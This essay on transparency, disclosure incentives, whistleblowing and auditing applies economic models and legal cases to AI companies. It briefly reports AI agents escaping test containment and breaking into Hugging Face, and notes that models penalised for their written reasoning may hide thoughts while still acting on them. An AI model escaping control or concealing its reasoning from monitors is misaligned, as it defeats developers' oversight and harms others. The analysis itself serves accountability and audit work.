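Suppose a company's board wants to know whether a market will grow or shrink, and everyone initially thinks growth is 60 per cent likely. Half of advisers are able and always read the evidence correctly, while the other half are weak and read it correctly 75 per cent of the time. An adviser does not know which type she is and cares only whether the board thinks she is able. The board sees her forecast but never learns whether the market grew.

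If advisers report what they find, able ones forecast growth 60 per cent of the time. Weak ones do so 55 per cent of the time, made up of 45 per cent when growth is coming (0.60 × 0.75) and 10 per cent when it is not (0.40 × 0.25). The board can then work out how likely it is that an adviser is able, given her forecast:

P(able | forecasts growth) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.52

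P(able | forecasts decline) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.47

Forecasting decline makes an adviser look slightly less able, because decline is less likely than growth and weak advisers predict it by mistake more often. An adviser whose evidence points to decline can be 82 per cent sure that the market will shrink and still forecast growth to protect her reputation. Once every adviser does this, the board learns nothing from the forecasts and still thinks each adviser is 50 per cent likely to be able. No adviser gains by forecasting decline instead, since a board that took the forecast as honest would lower that estimate to 47 per cent. The advice is now right 60 per cent of the time, which the board could have managed without an adviser, whereas honest reports would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time.

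Suppose that the board also learns what the market did. If advisers are honest, the chance that an adviser is able rises to 57 per cent (0.5 / 0.875) after a correct forecast and falls to zero after a wrong one. An adviser with evidence of decline will be right 82 per cent of the time if she reports it, so the board will on average put her chance of being able at 47 per cent. If she forecasts growth instead, she will be right only 18 per cent of the time, and the average drops to 10 per cent. Advisers now do much better by being honest, so accuracy returns to 87.5 per cent.

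The temptation in the first case is small, three to five percentage points in the board's opinion, so an adviser who cared even moderately about the company would probably resist it. The result also depends on her not knowing her own ability. In other models, experts who know they are good, or want to seem good, exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else.

On Prat's reasoning, the Fed's five-year delay has an advantage that has nothing to do with keeping secrets from the markets. By the time anyone reads a transcript, they know what happened to inflation and unemployment, and can judge a member by whether she was right. They can do this only roughly, because nobody knows what the economy would have done at a different interest rate. (Developers who train AI models can create a related problem, because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may leave the offending thought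 out and still act on it.)

### When the discussion moves elsewhere

People who do not want a record can also talk somewhere else. Greenspan predicted in 1993 that publication would lead members to settle their positions in private discussions before the meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) explains why experts would want this. If competent experts tend to reach the same answer, open disagreement suggests that at least one of them is not competent, so they all gain by arguing in private and appearing united in public. When everyone attends the private meeting, the public one adds nothing. When only some do, they may settle the matter without hearing what the others know, and the decision is typically worse than if the whole committee had met in private.

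Such meetings did take place at the Fed. According to Meyer's memoir, Greenspan at first visited the governors individually before each FOMC meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Later he did this at a meeting of the governors the day before, where Meyer found the exchange of ideas far more genuine than at the FOMC itself. The regional presidents did not take part in these discussions. Between the two periods in the table, spoken disagreement fell by 71 per cent among voting governors, from 17 cases to 5, and by only 29 per cent among voting presidents, from 31 to 22. This fits the theory, but Meyer joined the Fed in 1996 and could not say from experience whether the visits had begun because of the transcripts. Private meetings also cannot explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out.

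The Bank of England has tried to keep free debate separate from prepared statements. Members of its rate-setting committee debate on the first day of a meeting and read out their statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues think this sensible, because prepared statements benefit from discipline and leave little room for conformity. An inspector reading the transcripts would find carefully stated reasons, but not the debate in which members changed their minds.

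The Fed is now reconsidering its practice. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026, wants a "family fight" in which members put each case as strongly as they can, and he thinks the tape recorder inhibits them, according to Kitco's *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, instead wants the transcripts and the staff's briefing papers published sooner, to make the committee more accountable, Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*. A task force that Warsh announced in June is reviewing the minutes and transcripts along with other communications, and he expected its recommendations by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

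Companies can more easily avoid leaving a record by letting software delete it. For years Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over its app store. In March 2023 the judge, James Donato, found that Google had left each employee to decide which chats mattered to the case and had not checked what they did. He also found that Google had assured the court it was preserving evidence but had not mentioned the chats. He later told the jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.

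Two other judges reached similar views in antitrust cases the US government brought against Google. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. Google had told employees to avoid terms such as "market share". Under a practice called "Communicate with Care", it had also taught them to copy in a lawyer and ask for advice when they wrote about sensitive business, which made ordinary business e-mails look like confidential legal ones. Google at first withheld tens of thousands of records as legally privileged and had to review them again when the government objected. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over its advertising technology, wrote that its disregard for the rules on evidence and its misuse of legal privilege might well deserve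 sanctions. Neither judge imposed any, because the surviving evidence was enough to decide each case.

Mehta observed that the trial had lacked the blatantly anticompetitive messages found in earlier monopoly cases, and attributed this to Google's training of its employees. An inspector who finds no incriminating messages at a company must therefore ask whether employees had learned not to write them. If chats are missing, their absence does not show what they said. Under the federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An auditor has less need to establish intent, because whatever the motive, she has seen less of the evidence and should give less assurance about her conclusions.

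Financial regulators can punish a firm for failing to keep records without proving that the missing messages contained anything improper. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to two US agencies because employees, including managing directors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal e-mail, and the bank had not kept the messages. During the same period, the bank had responded to document requests in other investigations, often without searching the phones those employees had used. In September 2022 the same agencies imposed penalties totalling about $1.8 billion on other large banks and brokers.

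### What an inspector may not demand

Google's employees copied in lawyers because of attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The US Supreme Court applied the privilege to companies in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981). Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug maker, had sent its managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court let Upjohn withhold them, reasoning that lawyers can help a company obey the law only if its employees tell them frankly what has happened. The privilege covers what the managers told the lawyers but not the events themselves, so the tax authorities could still ask the same managers about the payments.

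Managers of modern companies often need a lawyer to find out whether a plan is lawful, and they might ask fewer questions if a rival could later read them. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1827 that lawyer-client privilege mainly helps the guilty, because an innocent client has nothing to fear from disclosure. That argument seems too simple for these companies.

Attorney-client privilege also gives an honest company a reason to withhold legal advice from its outside auditor. US courts have generally held that a company gives up the privilege by showing the auditor such advice, and its opponents in a lawsuit may then demand the advice.

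Governments have a separate protection for their own deliberations. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold documents less than 25 years old in which officials were still discussing what to do. In 1980 a federal appeals court gave three arguments for withholding such documents. Officials would be less frank if they expected publication, the public might act on proposals that the agency never adopted, and people might be misled by reasons that turned out not to be the basis for the decision. An inspector may find the third argument perverse, because without the reasons that officials considered and dropped, she has nothing to test the agency's final explanation against.

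Judges widely accept that confidentiality protects frank discussion, but they do not treat it as absolute. In United States v. Nixon (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that people who expect their remarks to become public may speak less frankly, but it still ordered the president to hand over his tapes because they were needed for a criminal trial.

### Whether disclosure laws empty the archives

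Some critics of freedom-of-information laws argue that officials respond by writing less down, so that the public learns less than it would have under secrecy. Tony Blair, whose government passed the British law in 2000, later called himself an idiot for it, partly for this reason. Swank and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Alasdair Roberts on how governments have adapted to such laws, in some cases by not creating records at all.

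Researchers who have looked for a general effect have found little. The Canadian archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois (2003) compared government files from before and after Canada's access law took effect in 1983 and saw no clear sign that the law had changed what officials recorded. A study of British central government by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover (2010), based largely on interviews, found a few cases in which officials had held back, but no general decline that the law could explain. Officials worried more about leaks than about the law. Former ministers and senior civil servants made strong claims to a House of Commons committee, but in 2012 the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the law had had a chilling effect.

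An official who has stopped writing things down to avoid disclosure may not admit it to an interviewer, and a researcher who compares files cannot see memos that were never written, so both methods could easily miss the change in behaviour. The Fed's tapes were better evidence because they ran whatever the members did, and so captured the change in how members talked.

But the Fed's case was also more extreme, because its members knew that everything they said would appear under their names. An ordinary civil servant knows only that somebody might ask for a particular memo, and that an exemption may well cover it. She also needs the memo herself, because colleagues have to know what to carry out, her successor has to know what she agreed to, and a note of her advice may be her best defence if the decision goes wrong.

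## Incentives to disclose

A civil servant who keeps a memo because it may protect her later has a reason to show it to an inspector when she needs that protection. An inspector who cannot seize documents depends on motives like hers. Laws and markets can create such motives, and economists have worked out in some detail when they do.

### Reading silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, published the basic argument in 1981. A seller knows how good his product is, but buyers do not. He can prove its quality or stay silent, but he can't get away with a lie. Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3, and pay for a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would be underpaid, so they disclose. The silent sellers now have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with a 3 does better by disclosing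 too. Buyers then expect 1.5 from a silent seller, so sellers with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosing, so buyers can infer that any silent seller has a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. If it always worked, an inspector would hardly need subpoenas. She could ask every company for its safety test results and assume the worst about any that refused.

Voluntary disclosure often fails to reveal every seller's quality, because that requires several conditions to hold at once. Disclosure has to be free. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and proving it costs 0.1. If every seller below some level t stays silent, buyers value a silent seller's product at t/2. A seller at the threshold is indifferent when t − 0.1 = t/2, so t is 0.2 and the worst fifth of sellers stay silent. Claims also have to be checkable, because otherwise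 every seller would claim the highest quality and buyers would learn nothing. Everyone has to agree on what counts as good news, but a company that reports its model's skill at hacking may please investors and alarm a regulator. Sellers have to know the quality of their own products, and buyers have to know that they do. Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence to pay less for a silent seller's product.

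### Firms with nothing to tell

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye asked what happens when investors can't be sure that a firm knows its own quality. In a simple version of his model, quality again lies between 0 and 1. With probability q, a firm has learned its quality and can prove it. Otherwise it has learned nothing and can't prove that. Investors value a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms.

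Informed firms disclose if their quality is above some threshold t. The silent firms are then a mixture. Uninformed firms make up a share 1 − q of all firms, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed firms with a result below t make up a share qt, and their average is t/2. The average quality of a silent firm is therefore

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A firm whose quality is exactly t must do equally well by speaking and by keeping quiet, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

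(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2 = (1 − q)t + qt²,

which rearranges to

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0.

The positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

| Chance that a firm is informed (q) | Threshold (t) | Share of firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of all firms are informed, an inspector who assumes that every silent firm is hiding something will be wrong about seven in ten of them. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 launch, so it had no score to hide. As the share of informed firms, q, approaches 1, the threshold below which they stay silent falls towards zero and unravelling returns. If the inspector can establish from an invoice or a calendar entry that a firm ran a test, its silence about the result is therefore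 much stronger evidence that it is hiding something.

An attack in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a firm was informed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, so for those days OpenAI seems to have had nothing to disclose. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. In Dye's terms, OpenAI was informed and kept quiet if it ignored the signs, but uninformed if it missed them.

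A firm can also choose how much to find out about its risks. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 2012 that a duty to disclose known risks can discourage a firm from looking for them, since it must publish whatever it finds. Where disclosure is voluntary, the firm can investigate and keep a bad result private. An incident-reporting law may therefore do little unless another rule requires companies to monitor their systems.

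### Whether people are suspicious enough

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the other half of the argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their laboratory game, a sender received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for higher guesses, and the receiver earned more for more accurate ones. If both reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, a receiver who saw a blank would guess 1.

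Senders showed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. When receivers saw no number, they overestimated the withheld number on average. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so withholding low numbers was a sensible choice. When the experimenters told participants the actual number after each round, play moved towards full disclosure.

Shoppers spending real money have also failed to assume the worst when a seller disclosed nothing. Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American food until 1994. The economist Alan Mathios found that every low-fat salad dressing in his supermarket data already carried one, while most of the fattier dressings did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory. The labels could not have hurt them if shoppers had already treated every unlabelled bottle as the worst on the shelf.

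Outsiders who read a company's safety reports may never learn what the company left out, so they get little practice at being suspicious. Shoppers, by contrast, eventually see the label, and participants in an experiment see the number that was withheld. A professional auditor can partly make up for this lack of feedback by listing the results she expects before she opens the report, so that she notices if any are missing.

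### Rewarding confession

The disclosers discussed so far had good news to prove, but people who have broken a rule need a different incentive. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) analysed one in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the state charges slightly less than $100,000 to any factory that reports its own spill, the factory is better off reporting. Spilling still costs almost as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The state also saves the cost of investigating those who come forward, and can clean up sooner.

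Offering a lower fine to factories that confess to a spill works only if those that stay silent face a credible threat. If the fine for a concealed spill were $1 million and the chance of detection only 1 per cent, the expected fine would be $10,000, and no factory would pay $100,000 to confess. The factory also has to know that it has spilled something.

Cartels are a good target for this approach because several firms share the secret. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation had begun. The second to confess could not get the same guarantee, so each firm now had to worry that a partner would confess first, as well as that the government would discover the cartel.

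Nathan Miller estimated the effect of leniency in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using cartel cases the department brought over 20 years. He could not count undiscovered cartels, so he predicted how leniency would change the number discovered. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Discoveries rose and then fell as predicted. Miller's model implies that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. These figures come from one policy change in one country, and they would be wrong if something else, such as a shift in the department's priorities, had caused the same rise and fall.

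Firms that confess to a conspiracy hand over e-mails, diaries and the names of people who attended meetings, which prosecutors can check against other firms' records. A company that conceals an accident of its own has no fellow conspirators who might confess first, but its employees could reveal the accident.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees detected 17 per cent of them. Journalists and industry regulators, such as those for energy or aviation, each accounted for 13 per cent. Auditors accounted for 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices company accounts, for 7 per cent. The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, which later work by the same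 economists puts at about a third of the total.

Employees are good at exposing fraud because they learn of it in the course of their work, whereas an auditor has to find it. But they also have the most to lose by disclosing it. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name became public, the whistleblower said he had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen his job change significantly.

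Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in the sample, but 14 per cent of those in industries where they could not expect a reward. Health care may differ in other ways, though it isn't obvious why its employees would be so much more willing to expose fraud without a reward. Since 2010 Congress has also required the SEC to pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of penalties that exceed $1 million.

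### Reporting rules for AI companies

Until 2024, a departing OpenAI employee who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing her vested shares, which were often worth far more than her salary. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Legislators have since begun to push companies towards disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on incident reporting by developers of the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the two best-known state laws with the European Union's AI Act, as they stand in December 2026.

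| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
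| Whistleblowers | Its own protection for some safety staff | No section of its own; general labour law applies | General whistleblower directive applies |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the deadlines in California, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists New York's fines. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law.

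The American fines look small by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning. If California had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. A company with annual revenue above $500 million, the level at which the stricter duties begin in both states, might well expect to lose more than that from the bad publicity if it reported the incident.

Both states have tried to make reporting less risky for companies by keeping the reports confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, as CalMatters notes, and New York does the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes since 1976. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an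 unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. But confidentiality also means customers can't tell a company with no incidents from one that has reported incidents only to the state. California's emergency office is due to publish only anonymous totals.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may matter more than its reporting deadlines. According to the law firm O'Melveny, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August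 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The European definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property. The code that accompanies the AI Act gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Such a breach looks closer to what happened at Hugging Face. But the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so it is unclear whether the Act covers such an attack.

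SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This resembles asking a firm in Dye's model whether it is informed. However, the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise.

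Under legal compulsion, OpenAI has given investigators a figure it had not published. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

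Disclosure carried risks, because details of a security hole can help attackers and an admission can help plaintiffs. Some of the unpublished incidents may also have been minor. It would therefore be rash to apply unravelling here and assume that the unpublished incidents were the worst ones. The attorney general would need the details to know how serious they were, and an employee might be able to supply them.

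SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger only if she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovered a danger outside her job would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a gap because much dangerous conduct in AI is still legal.

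A whistleblower's protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or private evaluators. The EU directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader. It protects contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

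### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said on 1 October that three safety researchers it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said in a statement on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety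 concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says each researcher mishandled.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and they describe three quite different situations.

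Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, nobody had handled such an investigation before, the company was writing its policies as it went, and he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had been given the access for recruiting, that IT failed to remove it when she asked, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

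Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which partly means being able to spot trouble by reading a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The three also deny leaking a story about a new OpenAI model to the press, and say the company never asked them about a board-level memo mentioned in staff rumours.

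Both sides may be telling the truth about much of this. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, particularly if the rule changed during the month in question, and "sensitive information" could equally describe an evaluator's briefing or an executive's inbox. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to welcome scrutiny, but it also has ordinary reasons to say little. Employers rarely discuss personnel files in public, and the researchers might sue, so an outsider can't safely treat the company's silence as an admission.

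The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. If staff can't tell which conversation with an evaluator might end their careers, cautious staff will talk to evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules for such contacts, as the letter asks, without discussing the three cases. SB 53 would do little to reassure staff who talk to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

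### Reasons that nobody can hand over

Rewards, leniency and legal protection can all bring out facts that someone knows and can prove. For example, if somebody at OpenAI took the whole file on the dismissals to California's attorney general, it might establish which policies were in force on a given day, what Korbak sent to METR, when Wang asked for her access to end, and who signed the decision.

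Incentives to disclose are much less useful for finding the operative reason. The people who approved the dismissals may never have written down how much each consideration influenced them, and they may not know. Paying them for a fuller explanation would not help if, like the shoppers who chose stockings, they sincerely believed a mistaken one. Leniency could make matters worse, because a witness who wants a deal has a motive to confess to whatever reason the prosecutor already suspects. Unravelling does not apply either, because an employer that dismissed someone for a breach of confidence and one that used the breach as a pretext can both say "breach of confidence" just as easily, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by what they say.

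She can learn more from OpenAI's other decisions. If an employee with no connection to safety work had committed a similar breach and received only a warning, the breach alone would not explain the dismissals well. A personnel manager would know about that warning and could produce a copy.

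## What an audit of an organisation can establish

An auditor would ask for that copy, and then for a list of every similar breach, because one lenient case may have been an oversight. Auditors follow a standard sequence of steps that accountants developed to check company accounts. They can apply it to almost any claim that leaves evidence, including one about how an organisation makes decisions.

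### From a claim to an opinion

A medical device maker might state in its annual report that its safety committee reviews every product before launch. An outside auditor first has to turn this into a claim she can test, because "reviews" might mean that the committee glanced at a summary, or that it studied the test results and could have rejected the product. She therefore needs a criterion, which is a standard for judging what happened. She might use the company's written policy, which could, for example, require five members to meet, to have had the test results for a week, and to vote before a product ships. If the policy requires very little, the company can easily comply, and the auditor will report that it did.

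She then considers where the claim is most likely to be false. A minor update to an old product is an unlikely place, and an overdue product with sales bonuses attached to it is a likelier one. Accountants use a simple formula to decide how much work this calls for:

audit risk = risk of a material error × detection risk.

An error is material if it is large enough to affect what a reader would decide. Detection risk is the chance that an auditor's tests miss a material error. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent chance of approving a materially false statement. If she thinks the statement is 50 per cent likely to be wrong, she can accept a detection risk of only 10 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If she thinks it is 10 per cent likely to be wrong, she can accept a detection risk of 50 per cent. Her starting estimate is a matter of judgement, so an auditor who trusts the managers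 too readily can do too little work and still calculate a 5 per cent risk.

Next she tests the company's controls, which are the steps it takes to prevent or catch its own errors. For example, its software might block a shipment until the committee's secretary enters an approval. The auditor can try to ship a dummy product without an approval, and find out who can override the block. If the control works, she can check fewer individual launches. For each one she checks, she compares the date of the vote with the date of the first shipment.

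Auditors sometimes do too little of both kinds of testing. *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives an example. It is a report by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. When Deloitte audited a consumer-goods company, it did not test any control over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the company's revenue. The sample of revenue it tested in one business unit was also too small.

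The auditor also questions staff. She might ask committee members what they read before the meeting, and product managers when they learned the result. People often misremember or misunderstand their own reasons, so she checks their answers against records they did not control. If the document system's log shows that four of the five members never opened the test results, she should believe the log over the minutes.

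Finally she gives an opinion, at one of two usual levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, and means high confidence but not certainty. The auditor states positively that, in her opinion, the claim is fairly presented. Listed companies' annual accounts need an opinion of this kind. For limited assurance, she mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, and then reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the claim was wrong. American companies' quarterly accounts usually get this lighter treatment. An auditor who has looked at very little can truthfully say that nothing came to her attention, so the reader also needs to know what she did. (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a separate scale of assurance for AI companies.)

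### What a sample can show

Auditors can rarely check everything. Suppose the device company made 10,000 small design changes last year, each of which needed a signed safety check. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that all of them were signed. If 5 per cent of the changes had no signature, the chance of drawing 59 signed ones in a row would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

An auditor who finds no missing signatures in a random sample of 59 changes can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the changes lack one. This means that if the true rate were 5 per cent or higher, a clean sample would turn up less than once in 20 attempts. The total number of changes hardly matters, and 59 would also be enough for a million. If the auditor allows one fault in the sample, she needs 93 items to make the same claim. At the same confidence, ruling out a fault rate of 1 per cent takes 299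 clean items, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

Random sampling works well for finding faults scattered among many similar items, but a decision may depend on a single message. If 10,000 messages concern a launch and one of them settled the decision, a random sample of 59 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including that message (59 / 10,000). For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read 9,500. Even if she read the message, she might not recognise its importance, because "let's keep to the date we discussed" means little to someone who missed the discussion.

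To find the message, a sensible auditor would instead start from the launch and work backwards, finding out who could authorise it and reading what those people sent and received in the days before. This is much more likely to succeed than a random draw, but she can no longer calculate how likely she is to have missed something. Random sampling is limited too, because she can draw only from the messages the company kept.

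### A committee that approved a choice already made

Suppose the safety committee meets on 10 March to consider a new infusion pump. All five members attend, and they have had the test results for a week. According to the minutes, they spend an hour discussing the pump's battery, which sometimes overheats, and then approve the pump unanimously. The company ships it on 20 March. The launch meets every requirement in the company's policy.

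But on 1 February the chief executive had promised the pump to a chain of hospitals by the end of March, and every member of the committee knew it. If they had voted no, he would have shipped it anyway. An auditor could accurately report that the committee had reviewed the pump before launch, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the review had affected the launch.

The records of this launch are enough for the auditor to show that the company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure affected the decision. For that, she would need to know what would have happened if the committee had objected, and the records cover only what did happen.

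The committee's other decisions can help show whether it has real power. If it has approved all 40 products it has considered, it may be a rubber stamp, or engineers may expect it to be strict and so fix or abandon weak designs before submitting them. The auditor can look for designs that engineers changed or dropped shortly before a review, and ask them why. One launch that the committee delayed at real cost to the company would be better evidence of its power than any number of approvals.

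An auditor can also check what money the company committed before the vote. If it had already made a non-refundable payment for factory time, its managers probably did not expect a refusal. They may have had good reason, such as excellent test results, so an early payment does not prove that the review was a formality, but it gives the auditor something specific to ask about.

### Fraud that nobody found

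Large listed companies publish accounts every year that have been audited to reasonable assurance, yet some of them still commit fraud. Undiscovered frauds are hard to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American companies in 2001. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn.

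Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who did not want to take on another Enron. Journalists and investors also searched these companies for the next scandal. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light in the following 25 months. Nobody had foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds.

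The method needs two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have committed fraud as often as other companies did, and the scrutiny must have exposed all of it. The share of frauds that come to light in normal times is then

rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

For instance, if 1 per cent of other companies and 3 per cent of former Andersen clients were caught, the share of frauds normally caught would be one third. The economists estimate this share at 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.33 suggests that about 10 per cent were committing fraud, whether or not they were caught. All of these frauds are alleged, because the companies settled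 the cases before a verdict.

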